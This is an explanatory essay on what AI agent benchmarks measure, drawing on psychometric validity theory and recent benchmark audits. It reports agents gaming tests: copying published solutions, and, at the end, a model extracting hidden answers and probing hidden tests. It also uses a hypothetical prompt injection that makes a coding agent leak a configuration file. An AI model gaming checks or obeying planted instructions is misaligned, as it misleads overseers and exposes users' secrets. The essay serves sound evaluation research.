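# What AI agent benchmarks measure: defining capability, safety, skill combinations, runtime supply-chain threats, human oversight and coding value

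## Agents, benchmarks and constructs

An AI agent benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems that act on computers rather than only answer questions. A task might be to repair a faulty program, buy something on a mock website, or sort a mailbox in which someone has planted a malicious message. The result is usually a percentage, which developers, buyers and regulators then use to describe a system in broader terms, such as "capable" or "safe". It is often unclear whether the percentage supports the description. Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of intelligence and personality, and most of the vocabulary for dealing with it comes from them.

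### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its outputs become actions. The software around the model, called the harness, gives the model its tools, runs the task and records the result. At each turn of the loop, the harness sends the model the task, a record of the run so far and a description of every available tool. The model produces text that names a tool and fills in its inputs, such as a command to open a certain file. The harness executes the command, adds the output to the record and sends everything back. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

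A tool is a single operation the model can call, such as reading a file or running a command. A skill is an installable bundle of instructions and scripts that extends what an agent can do. It might contain a page of plain English on how a company formats its reports, plus a script that builds one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), published by the AI company Anthropic in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting a harness to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools over this protocol. A firm might run one server for its database and another for its ticket system, and any harness that supports the protocol can use both. The instructions in a skill and the tool descriptions from an MCP server reach the model as text alongside the task, so whatever an agent loads can change what it does next.

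Suppose a firm's coding agent has two installed skills, one that reads files on the firm's machines and one that sends network requests. An engineer asks the agent to make the billing program accept dates in a second format. The agent reads the code, finds a date-handling library recommended in some online documentation, downloads it, writes the change, asks the engineer for approval and submits the change. An evaluator might want to measure at least six different things about this ordinary task.

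### From an abstract quality to a number

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates four parts of a benchmark using a much simpler test, GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics word problems. The phenomenon is what the test is supposed to measure, here multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer the word problems with a short free response. The metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it equals the reference answer. The claim is whatever researchers or their readers conclude from the score.

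In psychology, a construct is the abstract quality that a test is meant to measure. Its operationalisation consists of the tasks, environment and scoring rule that turn it into a number.

Solving a GSM8K problem takes reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so a model could fail because it multiplies badly. The GSM8K team gave its own model a calculator for this reason but did not build one into the benchmark, and Bean and colleagues point out that scores may then differ because of the test setup. Models also do significantly worse on newly written questions of the same type, probably because some of the original questions had leaked into training data. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but that problems arise when people treat the result as a measure of "logical reasoning".

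An agent benchmark has the same four parts, but more can go wrong in each. Its designers have to specify a working environment for the task, with files, programs and sometimes simulated people. Its metric has to check what the agent changed in that environment, and an agent may pass the check without finishing the job.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct, for a stated use. The term came from an American Psychological Association committee that began work in 1950 to specify what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), gave the standard account of the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Their problem was that many psychological qualities, such as anxiety, have no agreed standard to check a test against, whereas a thermometer can be checked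 against melting points.

Cronbach and Meehl give an invented example in which a test correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation needs no further defence if the test is used only to predict sweating. But if a psychologist claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations have to be considered. The test might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students take failure badly. Suppose it also correlates .68 with an established anxiety scale and .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The ambition explanation then looks weak. No single result settles the question, and Cronbach and Meehl insist that the evidence can only establish a degree of validity, never that the test "is valid".

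A nomological network connects such evidence. It is a set of expected links between the construct, other constructs and things one can observe. If two people attach different networks to the same word, they cannot share a validation. For example, one psychologist may use "aggressiveness" to mean open assault, while another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may show the first that it measures something else. "Safety" plausibly has this problem in AI, since one developer may mean that a model refuses to help with weapons and another that an agent does not delete a customer's database.

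Several narrower kinds of validity contribute evidence. Take a test of how well a coding agent protects a firm's secrets.

- Face validity means that the test looks, at first sight, like a test of that quality. This is cheap to obtain and easy to be fooled by.
- Content validity means that the tasks cover all the important parts of the construct. A test that hides passwords only in files, and never in chat logs or error messages, falls short.
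- Predictive validity means that scores forecast something that matters later, such as leaks during the first six months of real use.
- Convergent validity means that measures of the same construct agree. Two secret-protection tests with different designs should rank agents in roughly the same order.
- Discriminant validity means that measures of different constructs come apart. If the secret-protection ranking merely reproduces the ranking for general coding ability, the test has probably not isolated anything new.

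The last two come from Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), which reanalysed a well-known failure, a 1930s test of "social intelligence". That test and a companion test of general mental alertness both had subtests on memory, comprehension and vocabulary. The three social-intelligence subtests correlated with one another at only .23 to .31, while each correlated at .31 to .48 with the mental-alertness subtest of the same type, so the results did not show a separate social ability. Campbell and Fiske concluded more generally that every test score mixes the quality it is meant to measure with the effects of the method. For an agent, the harness is a large part of the method, so two benchmarks that share a harness may agree for reasons that have little to do with the construct.

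Forty years after the founding paper, Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* combined all these kinds of validity into one concept and named two ways a test can go wrong. Construct underrepresentation means that the test is too narrow and leaves out something important. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the construct. A mathematics test in difficult English lowers the scores of poor readers who know the mathematics, and a strict output format can do the same to a language model. A reading passage that some pupils already know raises their scores, a problem very similar to the leaked questions in GSM8K. Messick also wanted evidence that test-takers use the mental process the tester intends. This evidence is especially important for agents, because an agent with access to a computer may find the answer file and copy it.

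### What a score is valid for

Messick placed validity in the meaning of scores rather than in the test itself, and the same reasoning applies to benchmarks. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) quotes the joint standards of three American research and testing associations, which define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support interpretations of scores "for proposed uses of tests". *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) turns this into a procedure in which evaluators write out the chain of inferences from the responses to the claim, then examine whether the chain is complete and each inference plausible. Kane adds that evidence for an interpretation does not by itself justify a use that builds on it.

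A benchmark score may be fair evidence that the firm's coding agent can fix small faults in well-tested programs. A manager who cites the same score as a reason to stop reviewing the agent's code also needs evidence about how bad the failures are and who would catch them.

In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects that this arrangement uses one word for two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether a given use of it has enough support. He may well be right about the word, but whichever terms the manager uses, these are two separate questions, and the benchmark score helps answer only the first.

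Reliability is a separate property, the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Suppose a tester runs the coding agent on 100 tasks on Monday and again on Tuesday, and counts a run as safe if the word "password" never appears in the agent's outgoing messages. The count is 96 on both days, so the test looks reliable. A colleague then inspects the same runs' network traffic and finds that in 30 of them the agent sent out an access key, which the word search could not catch. The test gave consistent results but was not a valid measure of safety. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between very similar ways of measuring the same trait, and validity as agreement between very different ways of measuring it.

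### The state of language-model benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark designers attend to any of this, in what appears to be the largest such check in this literature. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, narrowed them by keyword and automatic screening, and had 29 expert reviewers read and code the remaining 445.

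The corpus stops at 2024, so it includes no agent benchmarks from 2025 or 2026, and it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Coding the papers also required judgement. On 46 papers that two reviewers read, their agreement averaged .524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are best treated as approximate.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they measured. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Most of the definitions (61.2%) also described a composite of several abilities. "Agentic capabilities", for example, includes recognising what the user wants, alignment and producing well-formed output. A single score for a composite does not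 show which ability failed.

Of the papers, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity. That figure is probably too high, because it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2% compared their benchmark with others on similar phenomena, which is necessary for convergent evidence.

The lowest figure is the 16.0% that used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The omission matters most for small benchmarks, and agent tasks are expensive to build and run. If one agent solves 62 of 100 tasks and another solves 58, each score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points (the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 100). If the results are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 7 points, so the four-point lead is no reason to prefer the first agent.

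Averages can hide other kinds of faults too. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, a 2026 position paper, compares older models on MMLU, a widely used benchmark, with newer models on MMLU-Pro, a version designed to be harder. It reports that the newer models still scored markedly higher. Better models, leaked questions or a test that has become too easy would each explain this. Distinguishing between these explanations requires the models' answers to individual questions, which most evaluators do not publish in a consistent form.

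### One run, six constructs

The billing-program run shows why it matters which construct a score measures. Each row below gives a different question about the same events. The unit of analysis is the thing being scored.

| Construct | Question about the run | Unit of analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the agent make the billing program accept the new date format? | The model with its harness |
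| Safety | Does the agent avoid causing harm while it does the work? | The agent's runs under stated conditions |
| Skill composition risk | Can reading files and sending requests together cause a leak that neither skill causes alone? | The set of skills |
| Runtime supply-chain threat | Is the library what it appears to be, and what did the agent take in along with it? | The agent and what it loads during the run |
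| Human oversight | Would the engineer notice and correct a mistake before approving? | The engineer and the agent together |
| Coding value | Is the change worth the work of reviewing and maintaining it? | The code change and the work it causes |

Suppose the new date format works and every test passes, but the library's setup notes contain a planted instruction for any agent to send the project's configuration file to an outside address. The agent opens the file with one skill and sends it with the other. The engineer sees only the code change, finds it correct and approves it.

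The run succeeds on capability but fails on safety. The planted line arrived through the supply chain and the leak used both skills, so further experiments are needed to establish how much each contributed. The engineer's approval was sincere and the code deserved it, but the approval screen showed no sign of the leak. The coding value depends partly on whether someone now has to remove the library and rewrite the change.

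If a firm averaged the six results into one number, a working date format could make up for a stolen configuration file. Messick describes the same drawback in an algebra test, where a total score lets strength in some skills make up for weakness in others.

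## Writing down what a benchmark measures

A question such as "Does the agent avoid causing harm while it does the work?" needs more detail before it can serve as a test. Evaluators can mean different things by safety, so readers can compare their percentages only if each evaluator wrote down the decisions they made in turning safety into a score.

### The path from concept to score

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) divides that path into four levels. It adapts a framework Adcock and Collier published in 2001 for the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure disputed concepts such as democracy and ideology. Its running example is text that demeans social groups, which a developer might want to count in a language model's output.

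The path starts from the background concept, which is everything people mean by the term. For demeaning text, this includes every social group and every view of what demeans a group. People also want measurements for different purposes. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, give the example of mathematical ability. A software engineer may want to measure it to learn how accurate a model will be in one application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare the model with human thinking.

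The systematised concept is a definition narrow enough to connect to observable things. Wallach and colleagues pick three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and a list of linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Each pattern becomes an indicator, a variable that records how often the pattern occurs in an output. The amount of demeaning text is the sum of the indicators, but the definition does not yet specify who will count the patterns.

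That decision is part of the measurement instrument, the procedures and materials that produce the numbers. Here the instrument consists of human annotators, their written guidelines and the formula that adds up their counts. An agent benchmark's instrument also includes the mock workplace and the program that inspects it afterwards. Evaluators apply the instrument to a sample to get the measurements, which are the fourth level.

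Each step can fail. A definition may leave out something important. For example, the list of patterns might omit common slurs, or the habit of calling people with disabilities "inspirational", and no later step will repair this because annotators count only what the list contains. Designers may also skip the definition and go straight to the instrument. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping. Their designers supplied only a high-level definition, so the crowdworkers labelling the data had to decide whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. If the crowdworkers disagreed, the score mixes several concepts.

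The instrument can also be faulty even when the definition is sound, for example if a bug drops one indicator from the sum. The sample may also come from the wrong population. For example, outputs from customer-service chats are weak evidence of how often a story-writing tool demeans people.

It is easier to check for such faults when the definition exists separately from the instrument. If the annotators and an automatic classifier use the same list of patterns but get different counts, the fault lies in one of the instruments. If they use different definitions, the disagreement could come from the definitions or the instruments, and the comparison alone cannot show which. A separate definition also lets more people take part, because members of the affected groups can argue about a list of patterns, but few of them can read scoring code.

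*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) argues that faults in successive parts of an agent benchmark compound. In Caban's illustration, an evaluation that loses 30% of its valid signal in task generation, 20% in simulation and 25% in judging keeps at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 of that signal, or 42%. Caban calls the formula a heuristic and could not quantify the judging stage for any of the benchmark set-ups it was applied to, so 42% is not an estimate for any real benchmark. The general point still seems right, since a perfect scorer cannot make up for badly chosen tasks.

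### What an agent benchmark has to fix

In *BenchmarkCards*, Sokol, Daly and colleagues (2024) offer a standard form for documenting language-model benchmarks, similar to existing forms for models and datasets. Its entries include a benchmark's goal, audience, tasks, data, metrics and limitations. The team interviewed potential users about the form and asked benchmark authors to check draft cards for their own work. The form has no entry for an agent's tools or for the source of an attack, which documentation for an agent benchmark also needs to cover.

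The eight fields described here are who acts, the unit of analysis, the source of pressure, the environment, the scored event, the comparison condition, the intended use and the exclusions. This list is a synthesis of several sources, none of which contains all eight.

The idea of recording who acts comes from the "actor and use map" in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), an audit of four agent-safety benchmarks. In R-Judge, the model reads stored records of agent runs and judges whether each is unsafe, so it works as a verifier. In InjecAgent, AgentDojo and AgentHarm, the model itself acts. A model could be good at spotting other agents' mistakes and still make them itself, and the three benchmarks that most models completed do rank the same models differently.

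Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* that naming the model is not enough to specify the unit of analysis. Memory, document retrieval, the software around each tool and the sandbox (the sealed-off computer where the agent runs) can all change the result.

The source of pressure is whatever pushes the agent towards harm. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, distinguish security requirements, which concern an adversary, from safety requirements, which concern accidents and faults. They note that either an attack or an honest mistake can break a rule such as "refunds above $50 require approval", so the rule's wording does not show whether a benchmark tests security or safety. The benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' audit suggest a further split by who the adversary is. In AgentHarm, the user asks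 for something harmful. In InjecAgent and AgentDojo, a third party has hidden instructions in material the agent reads. The source-of-pressure field therefore takes one of three values: none, user or third party.

The environment field also follows Xuan and colleagues, who want designers to specify the starting state, the actions allowed, what the agent can observe, how other parties respond, when a run stops and what gets reset between runs. These details can change scores substantially. Caban cites an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues with simulated shop customers, in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer.

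The scored event, which corresponds to the metrics and calculation entries in BenchmarkCards, has to be stated exactly. Wang and colleagues compute AgentHarm safety as one minus the average share of a harmful task's grading criteria that the agent satisfied. The benchmark records refusals separately, and they don't affect this score, so an agent that attempts a harmful task but meets none of the criteria scores the same as one that refuses. For InjecAgent, they count successful attacks only among valid outputs, which made up between 38.7% and 100% of responses depending on the model, so a reader also needs to know how the invalid outputs were handled.

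The comparison condition extends the "baseline results" entry in BenchmarkCards. R-Judge shows why it is needed. Its headline score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model finds). In the version that Wang and colleagues used, 52.7% of the 571 records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.690. Without this baseline, a reader would probably think 0.69 a respectable score. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than the program, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree.

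Intended use combines the goal and audience entries in BenchmarkCards with the use given in Wang and colleagues' map, which is a developer choosing among models. Branford and Kraft list four common uses, taken from Bordes and colleagues: improving a model during development, selecting a model, judging whether a model is ready for deployment, and researching what models can do. Exclusions come from the BenchmarkCards entries for limitations and out-of-scope uses.

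### Requirements that nobody states

Hong and colleagues examined how often designers of agent benchmarks state the rules an agent should follow. They searched a preprint server for papers from January 2022 to March 2026 and found 553 candidates, of which 413 remained after they removed papers on robotics and reinforcement learning. A language model then screened titles and abstracts for papers that propose a benchmark, leaving 301. On a sample of 100 papers, the chance-corrected agreement between its labels and a human annotator's was 0.88. The team inspected the 301 papers by hand and kept 80 that test the security or safety of agents with tools.

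They sorted these 80 by how specific the stated requirements are, and in particular by whether someone could check an agent's actions against them.

| Category | What the designers state | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | No security or safety guidance | None | 49 (61%) |
| Goal-setting | A general aim with its key term undefined | Do not fulfil "unsafe" requests | 19 (24%) |
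| Verifiable rule | A checkable rule for all of the agent's tasks | No help with a booking once any flight in it has been flown | 5 (6%) |
| Task-specific | A checkable rule for one task | Ask permission before clicking the button that creates a group | 2 (3%) |
| Unclear | Too little information to classify | None | 5 (6%) |

Of the 80 benchmarks, 68 (85%) have no verifiable requirement. All five with verifiable rules test agents for a single domain, such as airline bookings, where the tools are few enough for designers to list the rules in advance. Another 20 benchmarks test single-domain agents but have no such rules.

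Hong and colleagues first planned to infer the unwritten rules of those 20 benchmarks from their test data, but gave up because the tasks often conflicted. In CRMArenaPro, a benchmark for customer-management agents, one task requires the agent to reject, as a privacy violation, a question about whether a sales lead "should be considered qualified". Another task requires it to answer a nearly identical question, so no single privacy rule fits both.

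However, the 61% figure concerns rules stated as requirements on the agent's behaviour, and a benchmark without them can still have an exact scorer. AgentHarm never instructs the agent to put safety before obedience, but its designers expect the agent to refuse to forge a passport, and every task has its own grading criteria. A designer may also leave out the instruction deliberately, because telling the agent the answer would spoil a test of its propensity, meaning what it tends to do under stated conditions. This is a good reason to withhold a rule from the agent, but not from the people who read the score. Hong and colleagues also have reason to rate verifiability highly, because they favour guardrails written in ordinary program code, which work only with exact rules.

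Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) coded a wider set of 210 AI safety benchmarks for *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, the review that Wang and colleagues cite. The set includes tests of bias and toxic language in models that only produce text, so the review's percentages do not describe agent benchmarks in particular.

Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the benchmarks (81%) test only risks that the designers had already identified, with triggers fixed in advance. This is partly unavoidable, because designers have to think of a risk before they can write a fixed test for it. Only 72 (34%) state their blind spots, which is harder to excuse because doing so would take just a paragraph.

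They also found that in 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only metric is the share of outcomes in one of two classes, such as harmful and harmless. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. In a pass-fail count, leaking a test password and leaking a customer database each count as one failure. 143 benchmarks (68%) use isolated exchanges of one prompt and one reply. The billing leak could not occur in such a test, because the agent has to read the setup notes, open a file and then send it.

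### Coverage and the meaning of zero

A specification also has to identify which parts of the construct the tasks cover. AIR 2024, a safety benchmark that Yu and colleagues use as a case study, does this better than most. Its designers built a list of risk categories from government regulations and company policies, then mapped three earlier benchmarks onto it. The most comprehensive covered 71% of the detailed categories.

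A more alarming claim, and the best-known one about coverage, is that benchmarks contain nothing on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Its primary source is *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), which maps 194,955 benchmark questions onto a list of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities. The list, from the Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act, sets out what developers of the most powerful general-purpose models should assess.

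The questions came from six sets: MMLU, BBQ, Big Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Prandi and colleagues chose the first five from benchmarks in the public documents of five large AI developers, and added the sixth as a newer test. They left out sets that measure only coding or mathematics. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified each question by the capabilities and propensities it tests.

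"Zero coverage" means that the model assigned no question in these six sets to any of the three capabilities. All six sets contain fixed questions with reference answers. MMLU, which supplies 59% of the total, consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, and an exam question can hardly test whether a model copies itself to another computer. The result doesn't cover tests in which a model acts. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that developers also commission specialised evaluations, often confidential, from outside organisations such as METR and Apollo. They argue that public benchmark scores alone cannot demonstrate compliance with the Code, and the zero is good evidence for that claim.

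Later authors have overstated this finding. Caban reports zero coverage "across the entire public benchmark corpus", but the evidence comes from six question sets, a small part of what is public.

The zero is probably correct for the six sets. On 597 questions that human experts had labelled, the model found 76% of the capability labels the experts had assigned. That figure pools all 13 capabilities, so it does not show how well the model would recognise a rare one. But for the zero to be wrong, the model would have had to miss every relevant question among almost 195,000, in sets where one would expect few or none.

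The large counts in the study deserve more suspicion than the zeros. The study counts more than 100,000 questions as tests of the tendency to hallucinate, mostly because it treats a wrong answer to a factual MMLU question as a hallucination. It counts about 800 as tests of misalignment with human intent, but Prandi and colleagues found that most of these are about ethical theories from philosophy exams. A model could answer them correctly and still send the firm's configuration file to a stranger. Prandi and colleagues also report that the 9,502 questions on processing several kinds of media are largely text that only mentions visual material, such as a geometry problem that describes a diagram.

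### A specification for the billing run

We can now use the eight fields to design a test of how often the billing agent sends the configuration file's contents to an outside address when a library's setup notes contain an instruction to do so.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who acts | The coding agent, doing the work itself |
| Unit of analysis | A set of runs by one model version in one harness, with both skills installed |
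| Source of pressure | A third party, through one planted line in the setup notes; the engineer's own request is harmless |
| Environment | A copy of the billing program, a dummy configuration file containing a unique fake key, and a simulated network; the harness approves the final code change automatically; every run starts from the same clean copy and stops after 50 steps |
| Scored event | The fake key, in plain text or a common encoding, reaches an address outside the firm's approved list |
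| Comparison condition | The same runs without the planted line |
| Intended use | Choosing between two versions of the agent for work on this program |
| Exclusions | Other secrets, other attack wordings, leaks that the user requests, whether an engineer would notice, and how much each skill contributed |

Writing the entries down reveals choices that were not clear from the question. The question covers the file's contents, but the scorer checks only for the key, so an agent that described the rest of the file in its own words would pass. The designer can plant more markers in the file or add this gap to the exclusions.

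Suppose the key leaks in 18 of 200 runs with the planted line and in 2 of 200 without it. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which such a harmful event occurs, is then 9%. The agent also leaks the key in 1% of ordinary runs, so the planted line raises the leak rate by about 8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2. Without the comparison runs, the firm would attribute every leak to the attack.

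The evaluator should also report how often the agent opened the setup notes. If the agent opened them in only 90 of the 200 runs, and all 18 leaks came from those runs, the attack succeeded in 20% of the runs where the agent encountered it. A second version of the agent could have a lower ASR simply because it stops before opening the notes.

### When precision misses the harm

Making a rule exact can exclude cases that the original rule allows. In one of Hong and colleagues' benchmarks, an airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and someone has to judge what counts as asking. They suggest an exact substitute that blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce this, but the tools stay blocked for a customer who writes "I want my money back". Across three benchmarks, one of which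 had rules written by language models, the team judged that program code could enforce 93 of 126 requirements. The other 33 concerned matters such as tone, made-up information and the customer's intent.

Yu and colleagues also hold that nobody can fully specify safety requirements in advance, and Xuan and colleagues worry that early agreement on a few test formats will narrow what counts as competence. A critic could conclude that designers should leave the definition of "harm" open, so that a benchmark can catch harms they didn't anticipate.

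But a scorer always counts something specific, so a vague definition does not make a test broader. A scorer that counts deleted files will miss the billing leak whether the designers call their construct "harm" or "file deletion". The narrower name at least lets the firm see the gap before it relies on the score. With an open definition, human judges can count problems the designers did not expect, but each judge then applies their own rule, as the crowdworkers probably did with stereotypes.

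The critic is right that developers can aim at a definition once it is public. Yu and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value when people make it a target. They recommend continuing to search for failures outside the definition, by having people attack the system or by using software to keep generating variations on a prompt. Few benchmark designers do this. In Yu and colleagues' review, 33 benchmarks looked for new forms of risks already anticipated, and 2 looked for risks that nobody had foreseen.

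A fixed test and an open search can be used together if the test has version numbers. Suppose a tester notices that the agent sometimes copies the key into a code comment, which the firm later publishes with the program. Under the specification above, this would not count as a leak. The firm can add this case to a second version of the test, but it must also rerun the older agent on that version, because a 9% result from the first version and a 12% result from the second would not measure the same thing.

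## When completing a task shows capability

Capability is what a system can do given adequate tools and effort. It differs from propensity, since an agent may be able to do something it rarely does.

Whether an agent's budget is adequate depends on the claim the score is meant to support. Cybersecurity agents keep scoring higher as evaluators let them read and write more text, even when the limit rises by several orders of magnitude. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a score from a budget that stops such an agent early understates its general capacity for cyberattacks. If the claim covers only this model with this harness and this budget, the score may be accurate, but it may not apply to other setups.

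### Two premises

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) identify two premises for inferring capability from a score. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the capability. Outcome validity means that the score is positive if and only if the agent completed the task. When both hold, a positive score shows that the agent has the capability, and a score of zero shows that it doesn't.

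Each "if and only if" makes two claims, so the inference can break in four places.

| What goes wrong | Premise that fails | Score is | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent completes the task without the capability | Task validity | Too high | It copies the answer from a file |
| The agent has the capability but cannot complete the task | Task validity | Too low | A mock website blocks it for sending too many requests |
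| The scorer passes an unfinished task | Outcome validity | Too high | An empty file gets full marks |
| The scorer fails a finished task | Outcome validity | Too low | The agent writes "12 dollars" and the answer key has "$12" |

No real benchmark meets these conditions exactly. Capability comes in degrees, and an agent that can do a task may still fail it on some runs. It is more useful to ask how often each condition fails and in which direction.

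Zhu and colleagues turned the premises into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, drawing on 17 widely used agent benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience as designers. Its checks for task validity include clearing leftover files between tasks, keeping reference answers out of the agent's reach and writing an automatic solver that proves each task can be done. They also include investigating odd results, such as agents repeatedly failing easy tasks, which may mean those tasks are impossible, or succeeding only on hard ones, which may mean there is a shortcut.

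The items for outcome validity depend on how the scorer works. A scorer that searches an answer for the right phrase must account for negation, such as the word "not", and must not reward an agent for listing every possible answer. If a language model does the judging, the designers need evidence that its judgments match people's.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. They picked the ten for popularity and variety, so these counts are not estimates for agent benchmarks in general. Using the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced overestimation by 33 percentage points.

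### An agent that does nothing

τ-bench, from the company Sierra, tests customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a policy document while it looks up and changes records in a database. Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse.

The database stays unchanged whether the agent correctly refuses a request or never responds. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model of its time, passed 35%.

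They classify this as a failure of task validity, because an agent can complete the task without knowing any ticketing rules. But if the task was to tell the customer no, the silent agent never completed it, and the failure is one of outcome validity. Designers who see a problem with outcome validity would make the scorer check for an actual refusal, while those who see a problem with task validity could pair each forbidden request with a nearly identical permitted one, so that an agent has to tell them apart.

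The GPT-4o agent presumably passed some of the tasks that require a change to the database, all of which the silent agent fails, so its score of 35% does not mean that it was less capable than the silent agent. Publishing separate scores for permitted and forbidden requests would show this, as would printing the silent agent's 38% beside every other score.

### Shortcuts that agents leave alone

The silent agent got its marks by accident, but a more capable agent may look for an easier way to earn them. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term protocol validity for the requirement that an agent can't earn the score without the intended capability. The protocol is the whole measurement process, including what the agent can read, what it can change and how the scorer turns its work into a number.

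Their audit checks whether the protocol made a shortcut available (an exposure), whether the agent used it, and whether the resulting score overstates the capability. The answers can differ. In WildClawBench, a benchmark of long everyday tasks, an agent read a book chapter it was supposed to summarise, stopped without submitting anything, and received a perfect score. The score overstated the agent's capability even though the agent had not used a shortcut.

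AutoLab, a set of 36 long research and engineering tasks, shows the opposite pattern. Shao and colleagues found exposures in 24 tasks. In 11, the weakness was in the evaluation pipeline, the software that runs and scores the work. In 8, it was hidden state that the agent could read, such as files or settings the designers should have withheld. In 4, the answer was publicly known, and in 1, the test data followed a predictable pattern. So 19 of the 24 exposures come from how the designers built the test environment rather than from the tasks' subject matter.

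- One task asks for the smallest neural network that can predict the outcome of positions in a board game. The correct labels for the test positions sit in the agent's own workspace. A program that read them off would be perfectly accurate with no network at all. The records do not establish that the agent did this.
- Another asks for a fast program to sort 50 million numbers and times it on five copies of the same list. A program could store the result of the first trial and return it in the other four. The agent wrote a genuine sorting program.
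- A third asks the agent to search for an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts 16 inputs in order. The task description mentions that the best known solution has 60 comparisons, and that solution is published. The agent submitted it and received full marks.

The abstract reports "exposures and reward hacking" in 66.7% of AutoLab tasks, where reward hacking means earning the score without doing the intended work. The figure is the share of tasks with a shortcut available, not the share on which agents cheated. Shao and colleagues say that several agents completed these tasks honestly.

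A benchmark that scores a stored answer as highly as a working sorting program is invalid, even if one agent earned its score by writing a genuine program. That run is evidence only about that agent on that occasion. People use the benchmark to infer that any agent with a high score can write a fast sorting program, and this inference is false as long as a stored answer would score just as well. A later agent may find the shortcut, and the leaderboard would then appear to show progress in sorting when the agent had only become better at inspecting its surroundings. This becomes more likely as agents become more capable, so designers cannot rely on current agents not taking the shortcut.

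Messick's point that validity belongs to interpretations applies here too. If somebody checks an agent's runs and finds genuine work throughout, its scores are fair evidence of what it can do, even on an exposed benchmark. Shao and colleagues accept this for single runs, since they do not count a score as misleading when the agent left the exposed file alone. But scores from an exposed benchmark should not be treated as evidence of capability until somebody has checked the runs.

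On other benchmarks, agents do take the shortcut. In Frontier Science, a set of scientific research problems, the audit classified the scores of 331 of 494 passing runs (67%) as misleading, mostly because the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. In a hand-labelled subset, runs that closely matched the paper had an average score of 0.850, compared with 0.403 for the rest. Finding the right paper is a useful research skill, and it counts as a failure here only because the evaluators wanted to measure whether agents could derive the solution independently.

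### Three time horizons for one model

How an evaluator answers the same question about what to credit can change a headline figure by a factor of more than 20. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports an agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. To calculate it, METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person and relates the agent's success rate to that length. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon measures human working time, not how long the agent runs.

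In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had run on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using disallowed strategies, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained.

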